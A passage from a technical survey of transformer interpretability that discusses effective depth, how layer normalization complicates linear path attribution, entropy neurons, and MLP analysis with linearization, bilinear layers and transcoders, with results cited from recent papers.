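2. Feature engineering: the model builds features from context, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many neurons promote particular next tokens. Their number peaks at around 85% of the depth.
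4. Residual sharpening: neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

This would make neighboring blocks roughly interchangeable even though the model as a whole works in a definite order. The stages are a hypothesis based on averages over many tokens, and any one token may go through a different sequence.

Robustness to deleting one block is also weak evidence of robustness to deleting several. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed four consecutive blocks from the 24-block Pythia-410M. Removing blocks 12 to 15 raised perplexity from 34.7 to 126.5, while removing blocks 5 to 8 raised it to 15,978.

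### How much of the depth do models use?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much skipping one block of Llama 3.1 70B changes what later blocks write. Skipping a block in the first half changed this a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. The late blocks still mattered for the current prediction, so they seem to adjust it largely independently of one another. Most of these measurements come from ten math problems.

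Csordás and colleagues found no shift toward later blocks for harder math problems or for questions that combine more facts, although they had expected one. They then fitted linear maps between the activations of Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Blocks at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more blocks.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of depth across Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also finds it in protein models, where skipping late blocks usually has little effect on later computation, though the pattern is less clear in ESM3.

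Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) give a quantitative version of the ensemble view in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. If each of n blocks makes its own noisy attempt at the same transformation, and the errors are independent, their average shrinks as 1/√n. Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/n. In a fit to about 200 models, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell as 1/n^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3. If the blocks instead followed a smooth path in ever smaller steps, α would typically be 3 after full training.

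Liu and colleagues also found that most blocks of Pythia-410m turn the residual stream by similar small angles, and that consecutive updates point in largely unrelated directions. This is consistent with averaging, but blocks that each write a different feature would also produce unrelated updates. The researchers accept that blocks may form groups with different functions, with averaging only within each group.

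Kim and Lim measured dependence between blocks directly. For blocks i and j, they calculated

f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

which is how much block i changes what block j writes. In the threshold example, it is 1 − 0 = 1. For larger groups, they also subtracted everything that smaller subsets of the blocks produce, leaving only what requires the whole group. They divided its size by the size of the last block's output. For neighboring blocks in Pythia-6.9B, the averages were:

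| Blocks in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Last checkpoint measured | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The joint part grew during training in all seven models. Removing it always did more harm than removing a random vector of the same size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector only doubled it. The margin was small in Amber-7B, however.

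This is strong evidence against independent blocks, although some values exceed 1, so they cannot be shares of a block's output. The method also runs blocks on residual streams with earlier outputs removed. These inputs are unlike those the blocks were trained on, which may exaggerate the dependence. Blocks in the second half of the network could still be fairly independent, since the dependence in Pythia-410M was concentrated in the earlier part.

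### Tasks that need a chain

Some tasks, such as induction and questions that need two facts, require steps in sequence, but these sequences are short enough to fit easily into the first half of an 80-block model. Finding no deeper processing for harder questions is therefore not evidence that the model takes no intermediate steps.

Mathematics seems to need more of the network. Csordás and colleagues report that Andrey Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's blocks with little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but with a larger effect on math. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on math problems, later steps of a calculation did use later blocks. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern, so models may learn to use a fixed depth during pretraining on general text. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026)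 also finds that depth use depends on training. On a relational reasoning task, models trained with fewer constraints showed the clearest signs of using more depth for harder problems.

A model can also get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Each intermediate result becomes a token that enters the first block again, so the model can take many more steps in sequence than it has blocks.

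## How does layer normalization break the linear picture?

Path expansion either leaves out layer normalization or treats its scales as constants recorded on one run. In a real model, each scale depends on the layer's whole input vector, so every component affects how much the others contribute. Only the division by the scale causes this problem, because the other operations in normalization can be folded into the neighboring matrices.

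### What folds away

LayerNorm turns a stream vector x with d coordinates into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm has no μ or β and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, ‖x‖/√d. (Both add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Most open models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026).

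Suppose the next layer reads the result with a matrix W_I and a bias b. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the usual steps for folding the learned parts and the mean into the weights:

- **Scale and shift:** replace b by b + W_I β, and W_I by W_I diag(γ), where diag(γ) has γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- **Mean:** subtract from each row of the new matrix its own average. This works because subtracting the mean is itself a linear map. One can also center everything that writes to the stream, since no layer reads the part that the subtraction removes.

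The remaining step divides x by s = ‖x‖/√d, where x now has mean zero if the model uses LayerNorm. This keeps the vector's direction and sets its length to √d. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because everything except this variable scaling merges into adjacent weights.

### One scale for every path

Apart from biases, a layer now receives

W_I x / s = Σ_c W_I o_c / s

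Layer normalization divides every component's contribution by the same number, s, so the contributions keep their relative sizes. But if one component writes a longer vector, s usually rises, which shrinks the other components' contributions even though the vectors they write haven't changed.

Paths through different layers are harder to compare, because a path's contribution is divided by the scale s each time it enters a layer. Suppose the expanded OV tables have an entry of 6 for a first-layer head and 12 for a second-layer head. If the scale is 2 where the first head reads and 6 where the second head reads, their contributions at full attention are 3 and 2 before the final normalization, so the first head contributes more even though its table entry is half as large.

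Each attention score is divided by two scales, one for the destination and one for the source. Doubling the destination's scale halves every score in its row, which spreads attention more evenly, unless the model also normalizes its queries and keys, as some newer designs do.

### What a fixed scale misses

For a simple example, let normalization set a vector's length to 1. The stream is r = (3, 4), so its length is 5 and the output is (0.6, 0.8). One component wrote c = (3, 0). Without it, the stream is (0, 4) and the output is (0, 1). The component's effect is therefore

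(0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2)

With the scale fixed at 5, the estimate is (3, 0) / 5 = (0.6, 0). It leaves out that c also weakens the second coordinate by increasing the scale, even though c wrote nothing to that coordinate. The same rescaling produces some of the self-repair after an ablation.

A gradient gives a third answer. A small change δ to the stream changes the output by approximately

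(δ − r̂ (r̂ · δ)) / ‖r‖, where r̂ = r / ‖r‖

For δ = c this is (0.38, −0.29). The signs are right, but c is too large a change for the approximation to be accurate. The approximation is also zero for any change along r, including replacing r by −r, which reverses the output.

### Taking normalization out of GPT-2

One can test how much a trained model needs its changing scales by replacing them with constants. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that σ varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. Yet replacing every σ in GPT-2 small at once broke the model irreparably, and the replacement worked only when done one σ at a time, with some fine-tuning after each.

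Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their replacement is

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ_avg + β

where σ_avg is the average of σ over many tokens, frozen at the moment of replacement. Because σ_avg is a constant, the whole step folds into the weights. They made the replacements in this order:

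1. The inputs to the MLP layers, from the first layer to the last
2. The inputs to the queries and keys
3. The inputs to the values, where gradients were most likely to explode
4. The final normalization before the unembedding

Fine-tuning GPT-2 small took 300 steps in total, or about 157 million tokens, with two or three steps between replacements. An added penalty kept σ similar across positions. Without this penalty, the method had worked for GPT-2 small but not for larger models.

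As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned each model for equally long with its normalization intact. They compared the models on The Pile, a varied collection of text, after filtering out texts with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Original loss | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
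| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without normalization are 0.03 to 0.10 worse than the originals, but only 0.01 to 0.06 worse than the controls, which separate the effect of removing normalization from that of fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

On unfiltered text, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without normalization was 130, although its median of 1.09 was close to the original's 1.01. Three sequences caused nearly all of the difference. They contain tokens such as tabs and form feeds in combinations absent from the fine-tuning data. After the first of these, the model's loss on single tokens reached up to 5 million. Such a loss requires a gap of about 5 million between logits. Final normalization would make this gap practically impossible, because it fixes the length of the vector passed to the unembedding.

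This failure is avoidable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove all the chosen normalizations together but gradually. For RMSNorm, leaving aside the learned scales, the layer's input is

g x / s + (1 − g) c x

where c is a constant chosen to match the normalized vectors and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalization had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, and a version that kept only the final normalization had 2.53.

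Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization is the hardest to remove. With it, making the last stream vector longer doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Without it, training can lower the loss just by increasing the vector's length. If the right token's logit is 2 higher than that of the only alternative, its probability is 88%, and doubling the vector's length raises this to 98%. In their small models, the logits grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty for deviating from a target length.

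If we keep only the final normalization, every path to a given position's logits has the same unknown factor, which cancels when we compare two paths.

### What removal does for attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) fixes the final scale. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the actual direct effect of removing a head's output c from the final stream r and normalizing again:

W_U LN(r) − W_U LN(r − c)

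They did this for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 texts, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute error was 49% of the average absolute direct effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control, and zero in the model without normalization.

The zero follows from the algebra, because the two quantities are the same when the scale is constant. The 49% is more informative, and is a good reason to distrust the exact size of a single-logit attribution in GPT-2 small. It doesn't mean that half of all published attributions are wrong, because rescaling matters less for differences between logits and for ablations that replace a head's output instead of deleting it. An average error also doesn't show whether DLA ranks the heads in the wrong order.

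Removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method estimates the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the activation from another. It multiplies the change in the activation by a gradient, which takes much less computation than making every replacement. Researchers had blamed normalization for many of the method's errors, because the gradient through it ignores changes parallel to the stream vector. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the John and Mary kind, replacing the stream before each block. Removing normalization changed the error by an average of −0.026 on a scale where positive values mean improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Other nonlinearities must cause most of the error. One candidate is softmax, whose gradient is also misleading for induction heads.

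Heimersheim argues that freezing the scales in an original model probably doesn't hide important behavior, because models adapt easily to losing normalization. Their adaptation is weak evidence, since fine-tuning changes the weights and may build a substitute for whatever normalization did. The models without normalization are worth studying in their own right, but a mechanism found in one still needs to be checked in the original.

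### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons in the original models do depend on normalization. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding shows how they work. In GPT-2 small, roughly the last dozen of the 768 singular values are close to zero, so the unembedding barely reads the corresponding directions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, which makes the residual stream vector longer. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together.

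Suppose the stream has three coordinates and normalization sets its length to 1. The unembedding multiplies the first two coordinates by 10 to get the logits of two tokens and ignores the third. A neuron then writes 12 to the third coordinate:

| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stream | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Logits | 6.0 and 8.0 | 2.3 and 3.1 |
| Probability of the second token | 88% | 68% |

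The second token is still the favorite, but the model is less certain. DLA would give this neuron a contribution of exactly zero.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by setting neurons to their average activation, once with the final scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. Rescaling explains around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so these neurons also act in other ways.

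One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small becomes more active when a passage repeats, which is when induction heads make the model very confident. The neuron became less active when researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token. Limiting the neuron to its average activation on the passage's first copy reduced prediction entropy by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge. On ordinary text, it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

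Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 medium left the same neurons with large weights, but ablating them no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the effect of these neurons is probably only part of the reason. In the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small, ablating the top three lowered the entropy to that of the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

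These neurons show that the original models use the normalization scale to control their confidence. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modeling, which is fair for the average loss but does not account for this use.

### Growth with depth

The size of the stream also changes from layer to layer. If a layer's output o is at right angles to the stream x, then

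‖x + o‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖o‖²

Suppose the embedding and every layer's output have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. The stream then has length 2 after 3 layers and length 10 after 99. If normalization scales the stream to length 1, each output contributes a component of length 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Later layers therefore have to write longer vectors to have the same effect, and the contributions of early outputs shrink even if no layer erases them. In a real model, outputs that point along the stream make it grow faster, and outputs that erase earlier ones slow its growth. An output's length therefore means little unless we compare it with the stream's length where a later layer reads it.

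The first token is an extreme case. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its vector's length grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times the length of vectors at other positions. In the version without normalization, the length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on differences in σ encourages this, but the same thing happened in experiments without the penalty. A plausible reason is that with a constant scale, a vector ten times as long would give every later layer an input ten times as large.

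Most attention sinks remained after the change. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. A very long vector may help create a sink in ordinary models, but most of these heads evidently form one without it.

### Training without normalization

Some researchers want to avoid normalization from the start of training, mainly for speed or accuracy. The best-known replacement is Dynamic Tanh, which Jiachen Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025:

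DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned number, and tanh squeezes each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better functions of this kind and chose erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped curve and s is a learned shift. This function did better than LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images and DNA sequences.

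The exchange mostly makes interpretation harder. With α = 1, removing (3, 0) from the stream (3, 4) changes the output by (0.995, 0), so the second coordinate no longer changes. But contributions to the same coordinate now interfere. If two components write 1 and 2 to it, removing the first changes the output by 0.03, removing the second changes it by 0.23, and removing both changes it by 0.995. To make the step linear on a recorded run, we have to fix a separate factor for every coordinate instead of one for the whole vector. Because the function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the stream would also change what the model computes.

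*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparsely features interact in small language models, uses Dynamic Tanh because it makes the derivatives of a whole MLP block practical to compute. With LayerNorm, every output coordinate depends on every input coordinate, which makes these derivatives harder to compute.

Dynamic Tanh isn't a reliable replacement for layer normalization in training. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter model on different amounts of text. With 1 million tokens, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss by 27.3%, apparently by preventing the model from memorizing its training data. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 18.8%. Two of six runs with small Llama-type models failed to train. However, all of Verma's models saw far less text than is usual for their size, and Zhu and colleagues reported that Dynamic Tanh matched normalization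 in larger runs.

A purely linear replacement would be ideal for interpretation, but Chen and colleagues could not train an image model with one. Removing normalization during or after training works much better. Kanavalau and colleagues pretrained models of up to 30 million parameters on children's stories, starting with ordinary normalization and phasing out every normalization layer except the last. Their loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than that of models that kept all their normalization layers. *LENS* (2026), which replaces both normalization and softmax with learnable functions, also works better when it starts from a trained model than from random weights. Normalization seems to matter more for training a model than for running it afterward.

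In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 small that already used a piecewise linear form of attention softmax and simpler neurons. This raised its loss by 0.0087. Without the final normalization, a change η to the last stream vector changes the difference between the logits of tokens a and b by exactly (w_a − w_b) · η, where w_a and w_b are the tokens' rows of W_U. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the difference falls by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_a − w_b, so token a's logit stays above token b's if its lead is larger than that.

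With this formula, Somani proved that a small circuit for closing quotation marks gives the same answer on each of 1,280 prompts if no coordinate of the last vector changes by more than 0.01. But to make the circuit simple enough for the proof, Somani had to replace attention heads with short programs and retrain their output weights, so the proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit, not the one the model had learned.

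## Why are the MLP layers the main obstacle?

If we hold the attention patterns and normalization scales fixed, a model made only of attention layers is linear, so it can be written exactly as a sum of paths. An ordinary transformer is still nonlinear under these conditions because its MLP layers apply a nonlinear activation function to every neuron.

### Where path expansion stops

A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. If the stream is the sum of the components' outputs o_c and the normalization scale is fixed, the neuron adds this to the stream:

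f(Σ_c w_in · o_c + bias) w_out

The sum inside the brackets has one term for each component, and path expansion can split those terms further. The neuron's output after the activation function f also reaches later layers linearly. The obstacle is f, because f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b).

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and a and b come from two different heads:

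| a | b | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, removing a lowers the output by 1, and so does removing b, so together they get credit for 2. If we instead start from nothing and add each one alone, they get credit for 0. We could give each head half the credit, but that is only a convention, because the output of 1 requires both heads.

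With more inputs, each of which can be present or absent, an exact split may need a term for every subset, not just every pair. The first MLP layer of a model with 12 heads per layer reads 13 parts (the embedding and the heads' outputs), so each neuron could need 2¹³ = 8,192 terms.

MLP layers are also too large to leave out. The heads of an attention layer usually have about 4d² weights, while an MLP layer with 4d neurons has 8d², or about two thirds of the weights in the two layers combined. Elhage and colleagues point out that less than the remaining third can be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

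### Reading a neuron's weights

Some of the framework still works. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the activation functions have the same form as the logits of an attention-only model:

(Id ⊗ W_I^m W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_I^m W_OV^h W_E) t

The MLP layer's input matrix, W_I^m, has one row per neuron. The table W_I^m W_E shows how strongly each current token excites each neuron. The table W_I^m W_OV^h W_E shows the same for each earlier token, if head h attends fully to it.

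The activation function lets a neuron respond only when two tokens occur together. A single attention head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay". A neuron can avoid this error if it receives 1 from the current token "in" and 1 from "keep" through a head, and has a bias of −1. It is then active only when both tokens are present, and its output weights can promote "mind" alone. A second neuron can do the same for "at" and "bay".

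On the output side, the table W_U W_O^m, where W_O^m is the layer's output matrix, contains each neuron's direct effect on every logit. Neurons in the last MLP layer have no other effect on the logits, except through the final normalization scale. Elhage and colleagues also compared neurons' input and output weights and found some neurons for which the two point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons may erase information from the stream.

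This approach depends on each neuron responding to one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron writes in the same direction whichever of them activates it, so its weights mix several functions. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons, which they had expected to be fairly easy. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

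Researchers have tried to get around the activation function in three main ways:

| Approach | What changes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearizing on one input | Nothing in the model's output | New matrices for every input |
| Bilinear MLPs | The activation function | Someone has to train a new model |
| Transcoders | An approximation replaces each MLP layer | Training the approximation, and its errors |

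### Linearizing on one input

The first approach extends the trick of freezing attention patterns to every nonlinear step, as Golden (2025) did in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. For example, the Swish activation function is x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88. If we hold it at that value, the function becomes 0.88x, which gives the right output of 1.76.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization scales as well reduces the whole model to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the final vector. The method needs no training. Golden tested it on several model families, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the linear map is practically exact for the input it was computed from.

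The frozen function is not even approximately right for other inputs. At x = −1, it gives −0.88, while Swish gives −0.27. It also mispredicts the effect of very small changes around x = 2, because the true slope there is 1.09, not 0.88. The map therefore reproduces what the model did on one text but can't predict what the model would do if something changed.

The credit it assigns also depends on what one freezes. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream, Swish(g) · u. Suppose one component supplies g = 2 and another supplies u = 3, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Golden freezes the Swish factor, which gives all the credit to the component behind u. Freezing u and the sigmoid instead would produce an equally exact map that gives all the credit to the component behind g.

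Golden used singular value decomposition to study the matrices for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". A few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and many of the strongest ones decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Directions from the early layers did not decode to anything intelligible.

### Removing the activation function

A bilinear MLP has gated neurons with no activation function, so each neuron computes (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are two vectors of input weights. It can still detect a combination, since the product ab is 1 when a and b are both 1 and 0 when either is 0. Unlike ReLU, a product does distribute over sums:

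(w · Σ_c o_c)(v · Σ_e o_e) = Σ_c Σ_e (w · o_c)(v · o_e)

Here c and e both run over all the components, so the 13 parts from before give 169 terms instead of up to 8,192. Each term belongs to a pair of components, as in an attention score.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to analyze a layer without running it. For any chosen output direction, such as a token's row of W_U, the layer's contribution is x^T B x for some symmetric matrix B. The eigenvectors q_k of B, with eigenvalues λ_k, turn this into a sum of separate squares:

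x^T B x = Σ_k λ_k (q_k · x)²

The product ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Researchers have found interpretable eigenvectors in image classifiers and small language models.

The split gets harder to manage with depth. One bilinear layer produces products of two stream coordinates, two layers produce products of up to four, and ten layers produce products of up to 1,024. The method is also exact only for models with bilinear layers, although the gated neurons in ordinary models are nearly bilinear when strongly active, because the sigmoid in Swish is then near 1.

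### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer, in which only a few units are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders as a tool for circuit analysis and tested them on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each unit, called a feature, has an input vector e_k and an output vector d_k. If x is the MLP layer's input, the feature's activation a_k is e_k · x when that is above a threshold and zero otherwise. The transcoder's output is Σ_k a_k d_k. It is trained to match the MLP layer's output, with a penalty for active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then have a single meaning.

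Along the direct route through the stream, feature j contributes a_j (e_k · d_j) to the input of a later feature k. Here a_j depends on the text, while e_k · d_j is a fixed virtual weight. If the attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen, the routes through heads are linear too. Ameisen and colleagues use this linearity to draw attribution graphs, in which the connections into each feature add up exactly to its input.

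The thresholds remain, but the analysis restarts at each one. If a feature computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and both inputs are 1, the graph has two connections of strength 1 but doesn't show that the feature needs both inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They report these results for their largest versions:

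| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the features replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a separate transcoder for each layer, but it used different prompts, so these figures can't be used to rank the two designs.

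To study a particular prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, about 61% of the input tokens' influence on the output ran entirely through features, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

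Training takes the most compute. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take an estimated 210 hours on one H100 chip, and training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take an estimated 3,844 hours.

### Same output, different computation

Even a transcoder with no error could compute its output differently from the model. Suppose feature A makes the first MLP layer write B, and the second layer reads B and writes C. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with a single feature that detects A and writes both B and C. The outputs match, but the step from B to C is missing. If we removed B between the layers, the original model would no longer write C, but the transcoder still would.

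Training can favor the shortcut because the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. Two vectors of length 1, one for each layer, have a combined length of √2, or 1.41, so writing to a second layer adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature would. They acknowledge the problem. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in layer 1. If the model has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer, the collapsed graph doesn't show this.

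A transcoder has to match every MLP layer's output on varied text, not just the model's final answer. This requirement rules out many alternatives, but not the shortcut above, because the shortcut matches both layers perfectly.

Interventions are a better reply. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a direct connection is almost certain to pass such a test when attention patterns are frozen, so only the effects further along a chain are in real doubt.

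They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a long chain in one of them needs its own test.

Another check is to apply the method to a mechanism that is already known. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier research had traced this to neurons that promote years above the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found relevant features, but some worked differently from the neurons. One of the most influential features strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year was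 11. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain part of the mismatch.

### Are the features neurons after all?

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the computation inside each layer more directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They calculated the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of an MLP layer and of its transcoder, flattened both matrices into vectors, and measured their cosine similarity. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was only about 0.3.

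Nearly all of that came from features that copy single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a feature as a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Neuron features were a minority of the transcoder's features, but in late layers they typically made up at least around half of all activations.

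The other features also depend more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

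This suggests using the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each position and set the rest to zero. With a linear map trained to correct the result, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, but the layer's output was reconstructed less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the map was trained partly to match the original predictions. Ameisen and colleagues had found that without such a map, neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

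Transcoders still pick out concepts that no single neuron does. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons that each respond to several things, while the transcoder had features specific to red that combined two to four neurons. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while a neuron's almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts as units. Their derivative test covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how well these features predict the effect of removing a concept entirely.

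## Does the framework fit the designs of current models?

The equations so far mostly describe GPT-2. Developers of leading open-weight models have since changed almost every part of that design, including the residual stream. Whether an analysis still applies depends mainly on whether the new part is linear once we record a few numbers from a run and hold them fixed.

Researchers have tried the framework's methods on trained models with shared keys and values, latent attention, several residual streams and masked diffusion. For output gates, compressed attention and linear attention, the argument in this section is mostly algebraic.

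### What one position adds to another

Attention layers of many kinds fit a general form that García-Castellanos and colleagues use. The output at position i is Σ_j M_ij x_j, where each M_ij is a matrix that may depend on the text. In GPT-2, M_ij is a number from the attention pattern times a fixed matrix, which is why we can study the OV circuit without running the model. Newer designs change M_ij as follows, leaving out biases and rotations:

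| Design | M_ij for one head | Depends on the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | A_ij W_O W_V | A_ij |
| Grouped-query attention | A_ij W_O W_V, with W_V shared by several heads | A_ij |
| Latent attention | A_ij W_O W_UV W_D / c_j | A_ij and the scale c_j |
| Output gate | A_ij W_O G_i W_V | A_ij and the gate G_i |
| Compressed attention | Σ_b A_ib W_O S_bj W_KV | A_ib and the pooling weights S_bj |
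| Linear attention | A_ij W_O W_V, without softmax | A_ij |

### Heads that share keys and values

A model that generates text token by token has to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share the same W_K and W_V, while each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models use it, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B share 4 sets of keys and values.

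For head h in group g, the two circuits are

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

The layer's output is still an exact sum of one term per head, so path expansion and direct logit attribution work as before. But the seven heads of a group read their values from the same subspace. If their OV circuits are similar, part of that similarity comes from the architecture, and that part isn't evidence that training led the heads to learn related functions.

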